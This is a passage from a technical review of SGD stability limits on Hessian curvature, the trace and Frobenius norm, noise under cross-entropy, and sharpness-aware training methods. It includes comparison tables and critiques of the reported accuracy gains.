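A run that converges to zero loss must satisfy the limit on the trace. With a large learning rate, SGD may instead keep moving through a low-loss region without converging, and then only the limit on F applies. In Wu and Su's experiments on two simple kinds of network, training converged, the trace ended close to 2/η, and F was far below its limit.

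*Momentum in large-batch training* (2026) derives an exact condition for larger batches, in a setting where the Hessian is the same everywhere. SGD is stable if

Σᵢ ηλᵢ / (2B − (B + 1)ηλᵢ) < 1,

provided that every denominator is positive. It follows that the trace can be at most 2B/η. Suppose that k eigenvalues have the same value and the rest are zero. With η = 0.1 and B = 128, the condition gives these values at the edge of stability.

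| Number of equal eigenvalues | Each eigenvalue | Trace | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| 10 | 18.4 | 184 | 58 |
| 129 | 9.9 | 1,280 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2,267 | 72 |
| 100,000 | 0.026 | 2,557 | 8.1 |

A network comes close to the limit of 113 on F only if the number of large eigenvalues is similar to the batch size. With ten large eigenvalues, the learning rate alone keeps F below about 63, regardless of the noise. With a great many small eigenvalues, the trace reaches its limit of 2,560 while F is still small. Because of this limit, the trace cannot keep rising as models grow unless the learning rate falls or the batch size increases.

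### Cross-entropy and the edge of stability

Most classifiers and language models use cross-entropy, which the 2022 proof does not cover. Researchers often assume that the noise is proportional to the Hessian for this loss too. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) points out that the usual justification requires the network to give every correct label a probability of exactly 1, which would take infinitely large weights.

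They measured the relation in fully connected layers by comparing the diagonal entries of the two matrices. The noise variance was roughly proportional to the curvature raised to a power γ. For squared error, γ was about 1, as the bound assumes, but for cross-entropy it was larger. In their theory, γ lies between 1 and 2. If the same power law held along the eigenvectors, the proof would limit the sum of the λᵢ^(1+γ), which is F² only when γ = 1. With cross-entropy, the noise would then restrict the largest eigenvalues more than a limit on F does.

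Papers still use the simpler relation where the model justifies it. For example, *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves that, in its model, the noise variance in any direction is proportional to the curvature, up to constants.

Other work studies training at the edge of stability, where the curvature hovers around the limit. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) notes that the 2022 analysis does not cover this regime. Researchers who study it, including Andreyev and Beneventano, compare 2/η with the curvature of the batch losses instead of with F.

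### From stability to performance on new data

Wu, Wang and Su left open whether their limit on F helps explain why networks perform well on new data. Wu and Su later proved such a link for two simple kinds of network, mainly through the trace.

One example is the diagonal linear network, whose output is the sum of aⱼbⱼxⱼ over the inputs xⱼ, so each input has coefficient aⱼbⱼ. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the trace of the Hessian is close to the sum of the aⱼ² + bⱼ², which is at least twice the sum of the |aⱼbⱼ|. Limiting the trace therefore limits the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is enough to bound the test error. Limiting F limits the sum of the squared coefficients. Full-batch gradient descent limits only the largest aⱼ² + bⱼ², so a thousand useless inputs could all keep sizeable coefficients.

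In the matching experiment, the network was trained on 300 examples, and only three of the 1,000 inputs affected the correct answer. Raising the learning rate clearly reduced test error for SGD but hardly changed it for full-batch gradient descent.

SGD also ended with aⱼ² close to bⱼ², even when the initial weights were very unequal, while full-batch gradient descent kept the imbalance. In the ab network discussed earlier, this kind of imbalance raises F without changing the function. SGD's noise may therefore remove some of the differences in scale that make F hard to compare between networks. Wu and Su did not prove any of this for deep networks.

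### Building the norm into the training objective

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) lowers curvature by design. At each step it moves a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original point. This requires two gradient computations per step instead of one.

Deng and Pang (2026) extended the stability argument to SAM in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They found that λ₁³ is at most BΓ/(2ρη²), where Γ is an upper limit on the average length of the gradient. Their formula for the noise contains the SGD noise plus additional terms, so the same argument would keep F below √B/η. In the 900 image classifiers they trained on CIFAR-100, larger values of ρ were associated with smaller top eigenvalues. But accuracy could fall when ρ was too large, so the flattest solution was not always the most accurate.

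Frob-SAM, which Tahmasebi and colleagues introduced in 2024, targets the Frobenius norm. It uses the fact that F² determines how much the rise in loss varies between random steps. Its objective is

L(θ) + ρ²R(θ), where R(θ) = (2/ρ⁴) × variance of L(θ + ρv),

and v is a standard normal vector. At a minimum, R is close to F² when ρ is small. In the experiments, a separate weight that the researchers tuned for each data set controls the strength of the penalty.

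The program estimates the variance from n random steps, which takes n + 1 gradients per update. The experiments used n = 2, so each update took three gradients. If the two random steps give losses L₁ and L₂ with gradients g₁ and g₂, the penalty adds

(2/ρ²)(L₁ − L₂)(g₁ − g₂)

to the ordinary gradient, before any extra weighting. Following it downhill brings the two losses closer together. For a quadratic loss, an estimate of F² from two steps has a typical error of 140% to 280%, so the method relies on these errors averaging out over many updates.

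Away from a minimum, R also includes the slope. For a quadratic loss with gradient g,

R = F² + 2|g|²/ρ².

With ρ = 0.01, the second term is 20,000|g|². If F² is 1,000, this term is larger than F² unless the gradient norm is below about 0.22. The proof that the objective favours a small F applies only where the gradient norm is below ρ², which is 0.0001 here. For much of training, Frob-SAM may therefore mostly penalise the gradient rather than F.

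The table gives the test accuracy of ResNet-18 in percent, averaged over four random seeds. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Training data | SGD | SAM | Trace-SAM | Frob-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.81 | 95.54 | 95.04 | 94.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.00 | 78.62 | 77.61 | 77.16 |
| SVHN | 96.06 | 96.45 | 96.37 | 96.26 |
| CIFAR-10, a tenth of the images | 74.98 | 72.96 | 74.46 | 74.49 |
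| CIFAR-100, a tenth of the images | 37.64 | 36.87 | 37.50 | 38.30 |
| SVHN, a tenth of the images | 89.89 | 89.80 | 89.90 | 89.23 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% wrong labels | 82.78 | 85.42 | 87.20 | 87.57 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% wrong labels | 64.16 | 66.12 | 65.29 | 65.73 |
| SVHN, 20% wrong labels | 87.78 | 90.66 | 91.01 | 90.11 |

On the full data sets, Frob-SAM gained at most 0.2 points over SGD and did worse than SAM. The researchers say that their penalties help particularly when data is limited. On a tenth of CIFAR-10, Frob-SAM beat SAM by 1.5 points but did worse than plain SGD.

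Frob-SAM clearly beat SGD only when some labels were wrong, by 1.6 to 4.8 points. This makes sense, since fitting wrong labels tends to raise F. But Trace-SAM, which penalises the trace and needs only two gradients per update, gained about as much, so these results don't show that the Frobenius norm is a better penalty than the trace. Frob-SAM also had an advantage in tuning, because the researchers searched over six penalty weights and two values of ρ for it, but only three weights for Trace-SAM.

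These results don't show that a lower F caused the accuracy gains. The only reported drop in F comes from a separate test, on a small network trained on handwritten digits. Stronger penalties lowered F more in that test, but test accuracy was above 94% at every setting. To show that lowering F improves accuracy, an experiment would have to measure F in the same runs that gain accuracy and compare them with runs where a penalty shrinks the gradient but leaves F unchanged.

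SAM's results are similarly hard to interpret. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained networks with SGD and switched to SAM near the end. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, one to five epochs of SAM gave nearly the same test error as using SAM throughout, and the largest eigenvalue also fell steeply. Switching late lowers curvature with little extra computation, but it changes test error and the largest eigenvalue at once. Deng and Pang cite a 2023 study by Wen, Li and Ma, which found that lower sharpness alone cannot explain SAM's benefits.

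### Penalising the estimated trace

Another approach adds an estimate of the Hessian's trace directly to the loss. Liu and colleagues minimise

L(θ) + λ × trace(H),

where λ is the weight of the penalty. They estimate the trace with random sign vectors, as described earlier, and differentiate the estimate with respect to the parameters. Unlike a penalty on F², this one can also fall because some eigenvalues become more negative.

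Using every weight in the network makes training much slower. A faster version uses only a random selection of weights from randomly selected layers. With one probe per step, it takes 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as ordinary training.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the fast version raised accuracy from 94.00% to 95.37%, and the full version with five probes reached 95.59%. The baseline was rather low, since plain SGD reached 94.81% with the same architecture in the Frob-SAM experiments. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the fast version raised accuracy from 74.61% to as much as 80.31%, compared with 79.38% for label smoothing, a common way to discourage overconfident predictions. The fast version also slightly improved a small language model.

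Liu and colleagues report accuracy but not the trace after training, and their comparison of the two versions is a reason to doubt that a lower trace explains the gains. The fast version chose layers with probability 1%, and weights within those layers at a similar rate, so on average the penalty covered only one or two weights in 10,000 at any step. Both versions used λ = 0.001, so the fast one pushed the full trace down thousands of times more weakly, yet it achieved most of the accuracy gain.
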